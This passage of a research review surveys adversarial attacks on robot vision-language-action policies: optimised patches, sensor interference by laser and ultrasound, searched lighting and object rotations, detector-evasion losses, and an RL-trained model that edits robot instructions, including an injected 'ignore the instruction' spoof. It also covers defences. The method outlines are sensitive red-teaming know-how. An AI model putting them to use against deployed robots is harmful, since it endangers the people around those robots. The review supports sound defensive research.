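On average, the picture beat all eight older optimised patches, but only because of its results on OpenVLA. The older patches may also have been poorly reproduced. In the 2024 study that introduced UADA, a patch tuned on the same model and dataset made every LIBERO rollout fail, whereas the closest equivalent here made OpenVLA fail in only 36% of rollouts. A shorter search or a different position could explain the gap. When the researchers tuned the patches on simulated images instead, UADA averaged 37.5% on models it had not seen, compared with 19.6% for the picture.

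VLA-Hijack itself added 40 points to the picture's average, but only 8 on CronusVLA.

A larger picture may be more effective. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) added a "phantom" second arm to the camera image. OpenVLA then failed in 96% of rollouts and π0 in 55%. On π0, the phantom arm caused more failures than UPA-RFAS (24%) or EDPA (19%), but fewer than VLA-Hijack (79%). The comparison is imperfect because the phantom is an entire arm and may cover more of the image than the patches do. These templates also depend partly on optimisation, because researchers thought of them after seeing optimised patches come to resemble arms.

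### Where the patch lies

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put a 25 cm square on the table under the object the robot has to pick up. Their surrogate is FastWAM, a "world action model", a robot policy built around predicting how a scene will change. FastWAM derives its actions from internal vectors, and they chose the square's colours to increase the difference between those vectors with and without the square in view. Unlike the pasted patches, the square appears in correct perspective in both cameras, and objects in front of it hide it.

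The table gives average failure rates for one of two versions of the patch. The other version's rates are within five points of these on every policy.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (the surrogate) | 4.5% | 37.8% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 58.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 33.8% | 50.8% |
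| π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 51.0% | 75.8% |

Optimising the patch added 38 to 52 points over the random patch on the four policies the attacker could not access. It added only 27 points on the surrogate, because the random patch already did so much damage there.

Position mattered at least as much as colour in some cases. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to three other places on the table, FastWAM failed in only 15% to 24% of rollouts, compared with 37.8% when a random patch lay under the object. They had optimised the patch only for use under an object, which put it at a disadvantage elsewhere. But placing something under the target requires no access to any model, so a template-based attacker can do it too.

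The attacker could also exert some control over what went wrong by choosing where to put the patch. In six tasks with two movable objects, the team moved the patch from under the first object to under the second. Only 3% of 300 rollouts succeeded, and in 87% of the failures the robot still handled the first object correctly. This test didn't include a random patch for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the patch's colours were needed.

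In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran controls that help to explain why earlier studies disagreed about random patches. They put patches at random positions, sometimes covering something important. OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 31.3% to 51.0% with random noise and to 51.9% with plain grey. Noise was no worse than grey, so most of the harm probably came from covering part of the scene. The increase of about 20 points is close to what Xu and colleagues measured, and far above the 4.8 points in the 2024 study, whose patches never hid the robot or the objects.

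Pang and colleagues tuned patches on the general vision-language model from which developers built the policy. These patches considerably reduced some policies' success, but had almost no effect on policies whose robot training had greatly changed the features shared with that model, or whose action decoder refines its output in repeated steps.

### DMT-Attack: a search through natural textures

The remaining attacks test candidates on a policy as they go. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, look for a natural-looking texture, of the kind that might appear on a tablecloth, that makes a robot fail. Their candidates come from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture guided by a text prompt. The attacker leaves the generator unchanged and searches over its starting noise, an array of 16,384 numbers. The search has five steps:

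1. Train a small network to imitate starting noises that caused failures in an earlier search.
2. Have the network propose three new ones, and sometimes add a variation on an old success or a completely random one.
3. Turn each into a texture, and discard any with garish colours or too much fine detail.
4. Run the robot with and without each remaining texture. Early in the search, the score depends only on how far the texture shifts the policy's attention. Failures count later, and changes in the robot's movements count last.
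5. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the network towards higher scores, then return to step 2.

The attack uses no gradients from the policy, but it does read the policy's attention maps, so Xia and colleagues call it grey-box.

They compared it with random natural textures and with three older patches. For every method, they tried four candidates in ten rollouts each, kept the most harmful one, and tested it in 30 new rollouts per policy and suite. The "random" texture is therefore the most harmful of four, chosen by a very small search.

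The attack success rate here counts only rollouts that the policy completes without the attack:

| Texture or patch | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random natural texture | 7.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| UADA | 25.1% | 55.4% | 40.2% |
| UPA | 29.1% | 54.4% | 41.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 29.2% | 60.2% | 44.7% |
| DMT-Attack | 45.6% | 70.2% | 57.9% |

DMT-Attack's search adds about 38 points over a random texture for both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The attack is more effective against OpenVLA-OFT overall (70.2% versus 45.6%) only because a random texture already disrupts that policy more.

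Even the 19.7% overstates the harm of random textures. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed 18 of 30 rollouts without an attack. With the random texture, six of those 18 failed, which gives an attack success rate of 33.3%, but eight of the other 12 succeeded, so the total rose from 18 to 20. Rollouts also vary for reasons other than the texture, and the attack success rate counts only changes from success to failure. Over both policies and all suites, task success fell from 84.2% to 79.2% with random textures, to 52.5% with UPA-RFAS and to 40.0% with DMT-Attack. DMT-Attack's search still lowered task success by 39 points more than random textures did, since ordinary variation affects both success rates.

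In this study, the rollouts "without an attack" still had a plain black, white or red square where the texture would go, so the results leave out the harm from covering part of the scene. That harm could be large, since OpenVLA-OFT completed only 60% of Object rollouts with the plain square, but 98% with nothing added in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

DMT-Attack led UPA-RFAS by 13 points, which is about three standard errors if the rollouts are independent. It had the highest rate in all eight combinations of policy and suite, but in three of them, all on OpenVLA-OFT, it led by a single rollout. It also had an advantage in access, because it uses failures to shape its patches and the older methods don't.

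The textures also worked on tasks that were not used to choose them. When Xia and colleagues chose textures for π0.5 on five tasks from each suite and tested them on the other five, the attack success rate was 34.7%, compared with 1.7% for random coloured pixels. A detector trained on clean scenes flagged 45% of the DMT-Attack images and at least 97.5% of those with older patches. But by one statistical measure, random natural textures were even closer to real photographs than the DMT-Attack textures, so the search made the textures look somewhat less natural. Despite the tablecloth idea, they pasted every texture into the upper left of the simulated image and ran no physical test.

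### DURA: steering by the policy's answers

*Hidden in Plain Sight* introduced DURA, an attack that needs only the actions the victim policy predicts for images the attacker chooses. The attacker picks a target action, such as staying still, and an ordinary picture to start from. DURA partly turns the picture into noise, then uses a diffusion model to restore it in steps. At each step, it nudges the picture towards producing the target action and also pulls it 20% of the way back towards the unattacked version, which keeps it looking natural.

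To choose a nudge without gradients, the program makes K = 2,048 random variations ε_k of the picture's internal code. It pastes each resulting picture into recorded frames and measures the squared distance L_k between the policy's action and the target. It then computes

g = (1/K) Σ_k (L_k − b) · c · ε_k

where b is a baseline such as the average loss and c depends on the noise level. Variations with a higher loss than b pull g towards them and those with a lower loss push it away, so moving the picture in the direction of −g favours the changes that worked. With white-box access, DURA uses the policy's real gradient instead.

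The control is an ordinary picture that nobody has optimised. TMA-NES is a version of TMA that estimates gradients from the same number of queries as DURA but changes the pixels directly. The rates are shares of failed rollouts:

| Patch | Access to the victim | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture | none | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| UPA-RFAS | none, tuned on a surrogate | 26.0% | not run |
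| TMA-NES | predicted actions | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| TMA | weights and gradients | 58.0% | 99.8% |
| DURA | predicted actions | 100% | 86.0% |
| DURA | weights and gradients | 100% | 100% |

Black-box DURA added 79 points to the ordinary picture's result on π0-FAST and 46.5 on OpenVLA. UPA-RFAS added only 5 on π0-FAST, and TMA-NES added 10.5 there and 3 on OpenVLA. The queries themselves therefore do not explain DURA's strength. Searching among natural pictures probably helps because a picture's code has fewer dimensions than its pixels, so 2,048 samples give a less noisy search direction.

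The OpenVLA column is less reliable than the other. Its rates for no patch and for white-box TMA match those published in earlier studies, so the 16-point difference between no patch and the ordinary picture may partly reflect different set-ups.

DURA also provides much stronger evidence about π0-FAST than AttackVLA's low scores did. With access only to predicted actions, the attack did better on π0-FAST than on OpenVLA, the reverse of the order in AttackVLA. The FAST tokeniser may weaken some older attacks, but it doesn't protect the policy from this one.

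Besides disrupting the robot, the patch steers it towards a target action. OpenVLA's actions matched the target in 25% of steps with no patch, 67% with the black-box patch and 82% with the white-box one. DURA also withstands image compression better than Tae and Lee's gripper sticker. Under the strongest JPEG compression tested, it still made OpenVLA fail in 90% of rollouts and π0-FAST in all of them, perhaps because a smooth picture has little fine detail to lose.

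A printed patch stopped a real Franka arm while it was putting bread in a basket. The arm resumed when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence of an effect in one rollout, but the study reports no failure rate for the physical robot and no trial with an ordinary printed picture.

### Two scores for TMA on the same kind of policy

TMA made π0-FAST fail in 58.0% of rollouts in this study, compared with 24.75% in AttackVLA. The gap is largest on the Goal suite, at 78.0% versus 15.8%. Both studies count every failure as a success for the attacker, so their definitions don't explain the gap. Ordinary failures don't explain it either, because the policy failed 14.5% of rollouts without a patch in this study, and the closest figures in AttackVLA are 22% to 25%.

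The most likely cause is how each team adapted the attack. AttackVLA followed TMA's released code, which was written for OpenVLA's bins. With FAST, the attacker has to choose a target string of symbols instead, and some strings may be much easier to reach than others. The patch's position, the number of updates and the policy version could also matter. Nobody has varied these one at a time. Even the higher score greatly understates π0-FAST's vulnerability, since DURA reached 100% without gradients.

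### What the search costs

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| EDPA | weights of the victim's encoder or of its base model | 50,000 updates on 16 images each |
| VLA-Hijack | weights of one surrogate | 500 steps of 50 updates |
| Patch under the object (Liu and colleagues) | weights of one surrogate, a simulator | 8,000 updates on ten scenes each |
| Ancestor patch (Pang and colleagues) | weights of the ancestor model | 14,000 updates on four images each |
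| DMT-Attack | rollouts and attention maps | 200 rollouts, then 2 to 10 minutes of search |
| Black-box DURA | predicted actions for chosen images | 204,800 queries |

The DMT-Attack figures come from a small side experiment. In the main tests, choosing among the four final textures took another 40 rollouts per policy and suite. The earlier search helps most when the attack runs for only a few rounds. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 33.3% with the search and zero without it. After 24 rounds, the rates were 37.0% and 29.6%.

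DURA's queries would take about nine and a half hours at OpenVLA's usual six decisions a second, or longer if each query covers several frames. An attacker can use fewer queries, and DURA still reached 49% in one test with 128 variations per update instead of 2,048, though an ordinary picture would account for much of that. White-box DURA takes minutes on one H200, a data-centre processor, while the older patches take hours.

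An attacker must feed the policy thousands of doctored images to run DURA, and watch it fail repeatedly to run DMT-Attack. In practice, this requires a private copy of the policy or an interface that accepts any image. An attacker who can only leave an object on the table has to use a template or a patch that transfers to the policy.

### Retraining the encoder

Xu and colleagues propose a defence along with EDPA. They retrain only the visual encoder E, so that it gives nearly the same output whether or not a patch is in view. With E₀ for the original encoder, v for a clean image and v′ for the same image with a patch, the training minimises

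0.5 · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + 0.5 · ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term preserves the encoder's normal output, so the rest of the policy needs no retraining. The second trains the encoder to ignore patches. During training, the program keeps attacking the encoder with EDPA and restarts the patch from random colours every 1,000 rounds, so the encoder trains on many different patches.

These are OpenVLA's average failure rates:

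| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Retraining removed almost all the harm from random noise and lowered performance in normal use by 1.5 points. It helped much less against optimised patches. UADA did 51 points more harm than random noise both before and after retraining, so the defence removed the template's effect without reducing what optimisation adds. UADA still made 97.4% of rollouts fail on the Long suite.

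Even these results may be too favourable, because Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether they tuned the UADA and UPA patches again on the retrained encoder. If they reused patches made for the old encoder, an attacker who knows about the new one could do more damage than the results suggest.

### Checking the picture against the joints

A patch can change where a policy sees its arm, but not where the arm is. Robots measure their own joint positions, and Jiahao Wang and colleagues use those measurements to check the camera image. Their defence works as follows:

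1. From the joint positions, a 3D model of the robot and the camera's known position, calculate which regions of the image should contain the hand and wrist.
2. Score every region by how much its features resemble those of a robot rather than the background, using statistics from clean images.
3. Turn the scores into weights π_k that add up to one, and measure how far the robot-like regions are from where the robot should be.
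4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, find the regions most responsible and hide them from the encoder one at a time until it falls.

The distance in step 3 is

D = √( Σ_k π_k · d_k² )

where d_k is the distance from region k to the nearest region that should contain the robot. If all the weight lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch ten regions away attracts a tenth of the weight, D is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2.

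The team set the threshold without using any attacks. They added random-noise patches to clean images and chose a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of them. The detector caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. A rollout of 300 frames would still produce a few false alarms, but success without an attack hardly changed. The detector is designed to treat random-noise patches as harmless, so it usually lets them pass.

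Hiding the suspicious regions restored most of the lost performance. With UADA patches in view, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 0% to 64%, close to its 68% with no attack. Under VLA-Hijack, π0's success rate rose from 21% to 89%. The check also worked on the phantom arm, which image-only detectors mostly missed because it looks natural. A real robot arm picked up a toy duck in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

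Jiahao Wang and colleagues also tested two attackers who know about the defence. Both start from UADA on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. One adds a penalty for changing the features of the real arm. The other knows the detector completely and adds a penalty for raising D:

L = L_UADA + λ · D

With a small λ, the patch still makes the robot fail, but the detector catches it. As λ grows, the patch becomes harder to detect but weaker, until it does about as much harm as random noise. The attacker who preserves the arm's features faces the same trade-off.

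These results are encouraging, but they cover only one attack, one policy and one suite. UADA also tends to produce arm-like patches, which the detector is designed to find. An attacker who uses a different loss might find a patch that the detector misses. The researchers acknowledge that a patch could mislead the policy about an object while leaving its view of the arm intact. They didn't test DURA, DMT-Attack or the patch that Liu and colleagues place under the target, any of which might work this way.

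The check also requires a known camera position. After the camera was turned by five degrees, the detector could distinguish most shifted images from normal ones. That would alert an operator to a knocked camera, but the robot would also keep hiding parts of a harmless scene until somebody recalibrated it.

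## Sensor interference and room conditions, fixed and searched

Without a patch, an attacker can still interfere with the robot's sensors, shine a lamp on the table or tip an object over. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests fixed kinds of sensor interference. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searches for the worst lighting, object angle or picture position, and tests random settings for comparison. In 11 of its 12 comparisons, searching raised the average failure rate by 22 to 51 percentage points over random settings. But random settings often did serious harm too, and some of the searched scenes may have been impossible for any robot to complete.

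### Eight kinds of interference

Lu, Chen and their co-authors took eight known attacks from security research, six on cameras and two on microphones:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | What happens to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | a bright laser | light saturates the sensor and washes out the picture |
| Light projection | a projector | a false image appears over the scene |
| Laser colour strips | a flickering laser | the sensor reads one row at a time, so the flashes become coloured bands |
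| Electromagnetic colour strips | electromagnetic interference | rows go missing in transmission, and the camera decodes later rows in the wrong colours |
| Electromagnetic truncation | electromagnetic interference | the camera joins parts of the image in the wrong places |
| Ultrasound blur | ultrasound | the stabiliser corrects for movement that isn't happening and smears the picture |
| Voice denial of service | ultrasound | noise drowns out the spoken instruction |
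| Voice spoofing | a laser or ultrasound | the microphone picks up a command that people can't hear |

The team recorded how a laser and a projector affect a real camera, modelled the other camera effects on published descriptions, and added them all to LIBERO's images. For laser blinding, with I for the normal image and L for the recorded laser pattern, the program computes

I′ = (1 − α) · I + α · L

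The weight α is 0.1 at the weak setting, 0.5 at medium and 0.9 at strong. Two objects that normally differ by 50 brightness levels differ by only 5 at the strong setting, if the laser pattern is equally bright over both.

An extended version of *Phantom Menace* (2025) also describes the other camera effects. To simulate truncation, the program deletes a band of rows, moves everything below it up, and repeats the bottom rows to fill the gap. Even the weak setting shifts much of the picture by a tenth of its height. To simulate blur, the program averages each pixel with others along a path that imitates camera movement. LIBERO gives its instructions as text, so the team simulated voice denial of service by replacing the instruction with "None", and voice spoofing by adding an order to ignore the instruction and keep still.

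### Results by policy, task and strength

These are average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. Each camera entry gives the weak, medium and strong settings in that order:

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Laser blinding | 26 / 48 / 100% | 3 / 5 / 52% | 7 / 8 / 47% | 12 / 16 / 39% |
| Light projection | 28 / 58 / 61% | 3 / 4 / 7% | 9 / 9 / 9% | 14 / 15 / 16% |
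| Laser colour strips | 48 / 76 / 94% | 5 / 10 / 17% | 7 / 10 / 24% | 16 / 21 / 23% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 41 / 57 / 54% | 4 / 4 / 4% | 8 / 8 / 7% | 14 / 16 / 16% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 82 / 96 / 98% | 12 / 25 / 34% | 11 / 16 / 24% | 16 / 19 / 24% |
| Ultrasound blur | 95 / 100 / 100% | 4 / 32 / 55% | 7 / 11 / 39% | 20 / 21 / 32% |
| Voice denial of service | 100% | 38% | 82% | 62% |
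| Voice spoofing | 53% | 98% | 22% | 15% |

OpenVLA's clean rates are identical to those its developers published, so the team probably copied them instead of remeasuring them. This should matter little, because OpenVLA's failure rate under weak laser blinding is only about three points higher.

OpenVLA was by far the most fragile policy. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute the other policies' resilience to their use of several cameras, but also suggest that π0 and π0-FAST may have memorised which movements go with which scenes. The strength labels are only a rough guide to severity. For electromagnetic colour strips, a stronger setting adds more strips but makes them narrower, so they cover about the same share of the image. OpenVLA failed slightly less often at the strong setting than at the medium one.

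The averages hide large differences between tasks. With strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 9% of Spatial rollouts, 91% of Object rollouts and 90% of Long rollouts. Blur probably obscures the details that distinguish one grocery item from another, as image noise seemed to do in VLA-Fool. Yet π0-FAST failed in only 4% of Object rollouts under the same blur, so the remaining detail was enough for at least one policy to complete most of them.

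The "None" instruction is close to the blank-instruction test that VLA-Fool lacks. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT failed 89.8% of the time, π0-FAST 93.2% and π0 95.4%, close to the 90% expected of a robot with no usable instruction. But OpenVLA failed in at least 99.6% of rollouts on every suite, including those where the image is usually enough to identify the task. For that policy, the unfamiliar word seems to cause more failures than removing the instruction would.

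### On a real arm

The researchers also aimed real lasers, a projector, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference at the sensors of a Franka Panda arm. Without interference, the four policies together completed 33 of 40 attempts to pick up and place a block. With camera interference, they completed 12 of 240. The settings came from the simulation results, so these attacks involved a small search.

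The paper describes a strong match between simulated and physical results, but the π0 policies were much more vulnerable to camera interference in the physical test. Strong light projection made π0 and π0-FAST fail in 9% and 16% of simulated rollouts, compared with 19 of 20 real attempts. The real interference may have been stronger than the simulated interference. The policies may also have been more fragile because the team had adapted them to the real arm with only one hour of demonstrations.

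The voice-spoofing results matched the simulation better. OpenVLA-OFT failed all ten attempts, while π0 and π0-FAST each completed nine. OpenVLA succeeded in three of ten, compared with five without interference, but that drop could easily be chance.

### Training on the interference

As a defence, Lu, Chen and colleagues retrained the policies on a mixture in which 30% of the data had one of the six camera effects, chosen at random with a random strength. These are the average failure rates at medium strength, before and after retraining:

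| Interference | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 26% | 3% | 4% |
| Laser blinding | 48% | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Light projection | 58% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| Laser colour strips | 76% | 32% | 10% | 4% |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | 57% | 38% | 4% | 4% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 96% | 84% | 25% | 7% |
| Ultrasound blur | 100% | 56% | 32% | 4% |

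The paper says normal performance fell by about 3%, but its results show an average loss of 1.4 points over the four policies. The largest loss was on π0's Long tasks, where clean success fell from 85.2% to 77.4%. Training and testing used the same six effects, so the improvement doesn't show that the policies would work under a new kind of interference.

### Searching for the worst light or object angle

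*Eva-VLA* treats room conditions as numbers that an algorithm can adjust. Three angles set an object's rotation, and two coordinates place an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, on the table. The objects turn but don't move to new positions. Four numbers describe a light: its centre (x, y), radius σ and intensity I. Its brightness at a point z is

L(z) = I · exp( −‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ² )

At a distance σ from the centre, the light has about 61% of its full brightness, and at 2σ about 14%.

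The optimiser is a search-based method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). A search for a harmful light works as follows:

1. Start with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the four numbers.
2. Draw ten lights from it and run the policy under each.
3. Score every light by how much it changes the robot's actions and whether the task fails.
4. Move the centre of the distribution towards the lights with the best scores, and stretch it in the directions that worked.
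5. Draw ten new lights and repeat, for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if the scores level off.

If bright lights on the left do the most harm, for example, the next ten will tend to be brighter and further left. The score in step 3 is

S = −Σᵢ cos(Aᵢ, A′ᵢ) + λ · F

Aᵢ is the robot's normal action at step i, A′ᵢ is its action under the light, and F is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The score includes a large bonus λ for failure because a robot can take an unusual route and still finish the task. Suppose a rollout has three steps and λ is 10. A light that reverses every action but doesn't make the task fail scores 3. A light that leaves the cosines at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 but causes a failure scores −2.5 + 10 = 7.5, so the search ranks it higher.

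### How much the search adds

For comparison, the researchers drew random settings from the search's starting ranges. These are the average failure rates over the four suites:

| Policy | Normal scene | Rotation, random | Rotation, searched | Light, random | Light, searched | Picture, random | Picture, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 55.8% | 82.8% | 38.0% | 62.8% | 33.3% | 71.0% |
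| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 67.3% | 25.8% | 48.3% | 21.3% | 56.5% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% | 14.3% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 34.5% | 85.8% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 45.5% |

OpenVLA failed in more than 60% of rollouts under every kind of change found by search. Its highest failure rate, 98%, was for rotated objects on the Long suite. Random rotations on the same suite made it fail in 77% of rollouts, so the search added 21 percentage points.

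Searching made the most difference for the placement of pictures. Random placement added 7 to 17 percentage points to the normal failure rate, and searching added another 34 to 50. Light was the weakest of the three against π0.5, which still completed about 88% of its rollouts under the worst lighting the search found.

These gains show that choosing a setting by its results helps, but not that CMA-ES is a particularly good way to choose. The search could try 500 settings, while the random rate is an average over unselected settings. Picking the most damaging of 500 random settings might do nearly as well.

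In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving random sampling, CMA-ES and their own method 3,200 rollouts each on the Spatial suite. Each method could change 25 parameters, including object positions, light position, background colour and camera angle. Their own method also uses CMA-ES, but rewards it for finding scenes that produce different internal activity in the policy.

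The researchers kept the scenes in which a policy failed at least once in four rollouts but also succeeded at least once. They then tested the policy again on a sample of them, with these failure rates:

| Policy | Normal scenes | Found by random sampling | Found by CMA-ES | Found by the diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 3.2% | 70.9% | 72.1% | 45.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 43.8% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
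| π0.5 | 1.6% | 22.6% | 45.0% | 62.0% |

On π0-FAST, CMA-ES found scenes barely harder than those from random sampling. On π0.5, the most robust of the three policies, CMA-ES added 22 points and the diversity search added 39. Search therefore seems to help most when a policy handles nearly all the random changes.

### Could the robot still do the task?

*Eva-VLA* allows objects in any orientation, including upside down or on their side. Liu, Ruan and colleagues defend this by noting that cups get knocked over. But a robot can't put something into an upside-down bowl without first turning the bowl over, and they don't report whether the tasks remained possible. Five of the 16 suite failure rates for searched rotations are exactly 98%, spread over three policies. This could mean that the search tended to find scenes in which almost no policy could succeed.

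This objection applies less to the lighting and picture results. The light settings exclude extreme over- and underexposure, and the pictures lie flat on the table without hiding anything, so a person could presumably still do the tasks.

Retraining π0.5 on the scenes found by the search reduced its failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotated objects and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures. A successful rollout proves that the task is possible, so if the test scenes were equally hard before and after retraining, the task was possible in at least 43% of the rollouts with rotated objects. In normal scenes, the policy's failure rate rose from 4.0% to 5.0% after retraining.

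Zhao and colleagues build this check into their search. If a change makes the instruction false, such as by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, a repair program moves the objects back just far enough to make it true again. A scene scores zero if the robot fails all four rollouts. This rule is strict, because a robot with a 20% chance of success would fail all four 41% of the time, but it ensures that the robot has completed every scene that passes at least once. After retraining on its own successes, π0.5 completed 82% of rollouts in the diversity search's scenes, up from 38%, while its success rate in normal scenes fell from 98.4% to 95.6%.

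The permitted range can matter more than the search. When the same team sampled uniformly from the full range instead of near the normal scene, π0-FAST failed almost everywhere, and no scene had a mix of successes and failures. Four failures in a row don't show whether a scene was impossible or the policy was bad at it.

### An attack or an ordinary hard case?

*Eva-VLA* describes its changes as uncontrollable variations in the real world, whereas the safety survey by Li and colleagues lists an attack in which someone moves objects to mislead a robot. The robot sees the same scene whether somebody tipped a cup over deliberately or by accident. But a rare scene can occur more often under attack, because the attacker can recreate it every time.

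For π0.5 on the Spatial suite, the worst rotations found by search caused a 98% failure rate. Making the search's final distribution ten times wider reduced the rate to 18%, the same as for random rotations. Accidents would seldom produce such harmful angles, so the searched rate mostly describes what a deliberate attacker could do.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) tested spotlights on SmolVLA, a smaller policy. It tried 300 settings of the lamp's colour, brightness, height and beam width, using Bayesian optimisation to choose new settings based on earlier results. Across three LIBERO suites, SmolVLA failed in 23.7% of rollouts in normal light, 84.8% under a randomly set spotlight and 100% under the optimised one. An attacker hardly needs to search, since most rollouts already fail under a random coloured spotlight. Watanabe et al. see the weakness more as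 poor generalisation than as a security flaw that takes special knowledge to exploit.

The lamp also lowered success rates on a real arm. In 40 trials per condition, the most harmful setting cut SmolVLA's success at putting a ball in a bin from 67.5% to zero, and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25.0%. In *Eva-VLA*, by contrast, searched lighting barely affected π0.5. The two studies used different types of light and different training data, with only 50 demonstrations for the ball task. The physical tests didn't include a randomly set lamp.

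Training SmolVLA on images with randomly altered colours protected it from the spotlight in simulation, but also taught it to ignore colour. When the real robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball in normal light, its success rate fell from 78.8% to 48.8%, and nine in ten failures involved the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues avoided this by varying brightness and saturation but never hue. The resulting policy succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the attack.

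### What an outsider could do without touching the robot

All eight attacks in *Phantom Menace* work without contact, and an attacker can switch them on and off. But they depend on the hardware. Ultrasound blur needs a camera with motion-based stabilisation, laser colour strips need a sensor that reads row by row, and the voice attacks need a robot that takes spoken instructions. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which lasers and electromagnetic interference disrupted object detection, so the effects on cameras are well established. The trials on the Franka arm don't establish the equipment's maximum range.

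Tipping over a cup or leaving a picture on the table doesn't require touching the robot either, but someone has to reach the workspace first. Changing the camera's angle, as Zhao and colleagues do in simulation, would usually require handling the robot's equipment.

Using a lamp takes less skill than any of these sensor attacks. Watanabe and colleagues assume that the attacker can put one inside the workspace, although a strong light through a window might sometimes be enough. According to *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), physical attacks have to survive changes in distance, robot movement and automatic exposure. The lamp attack on the real arm survived automatic exposure, since it worked while the cameras were adjusting their exposure and white balance. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026)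 points out that light often looks like a natural part of a scene, so the lamp could also go unnoticed.

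## SABER: an attacker trained to edit instructions

SABER is a small language model that edits a robot's instructions to make the robot fail. It learns from simulated rollouts which predefined kinds of edit to apply, then edits instructions for tasks and policies not used in its training. Across six policies, it cut the average success rate from 93.9% to 73.3%. The tests are too small to show that training made the attack stronger, and they don't compare it with a fixed template.

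### An earlier use of a model to write instructions

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), Karnik, Hong and colleagues use GPT-4o to write test instructions for robots. They show it a picture of the scene and a short task name, and ask for instructions that a user might plausibly give but that might be hard for a robot to follow. GPT-4o writes five sets, and the program keeps the most varied one. The robot tries each instruction, and the program includes the ones that made the robot fail as examples in the next request.

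On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, this reduced the success rate of the 3D-Diffuser policy from about 90% to 53%. Asking GPT-4o to rephrase the benchmark's instructions reduced it to 66.9%, so plain rewording accounts for more than half of the drop.

OpenVLA picked up a Coke can in 76.0% of attempts with the standard instruction, but in only 30.8% with GPT-4o's wording. Karnik and colleagues stopped this test after the first round, before GPT-4o received any feedback from the robot. The result therefore measures the effect of a template-based attack, in which a fixed request to GPT-4o produces the wording, and doesn't measure the benefit of searching.

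### Choosing edits from a menu

SABER keeps the original instruction and changes parts of it. The attacker is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open language model with three billion parameters, and it has three families of edit:

- Character edits imitate typing errors by adding, deleting, swapping or replacing letters within a word.
- Token edits replace, remove or add a word or part of a word, or swap an attribute.
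- Clause edits insert a phrase or sentence, such as an extra condition or a request to check something first.

For each edit, a "find" tool lists the words or character positions that the attacker could change. The attacker chooses a place and a change, and an "apply" tool makes the edit. The attacker can use the tools up to four times, and the robot runs only after the last edit.

The finished instruction may differ from the original by at most 200 single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. For example, changing "plate" to "stove" takes four substitutions.

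### Reward and training

The attacker's reward for a set of edits δ is

R(δ) = R_O(δ) − λ · P(δ)

R_O measures the damage. For an attacker trained to cause task failure, it is 1 if the robot completes the task with the original instruction but fails with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. P is a visibility penalty between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of tool calls and character edits, and λ sets its weight. An attacker that makes no edits receives a fixed negative reward. The researchers separately trained two more attackers, one to make the robot take extra steps and one to make it violate more constraints.

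Training begins with supervised examples. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, uses the same tools to edit instructions, and the small model learns to imitate it. The second stage is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The program makes several attempts to attack the same task from the same starting scene and compares their rewards. In the standard form of GRPO, attempt i receives the score

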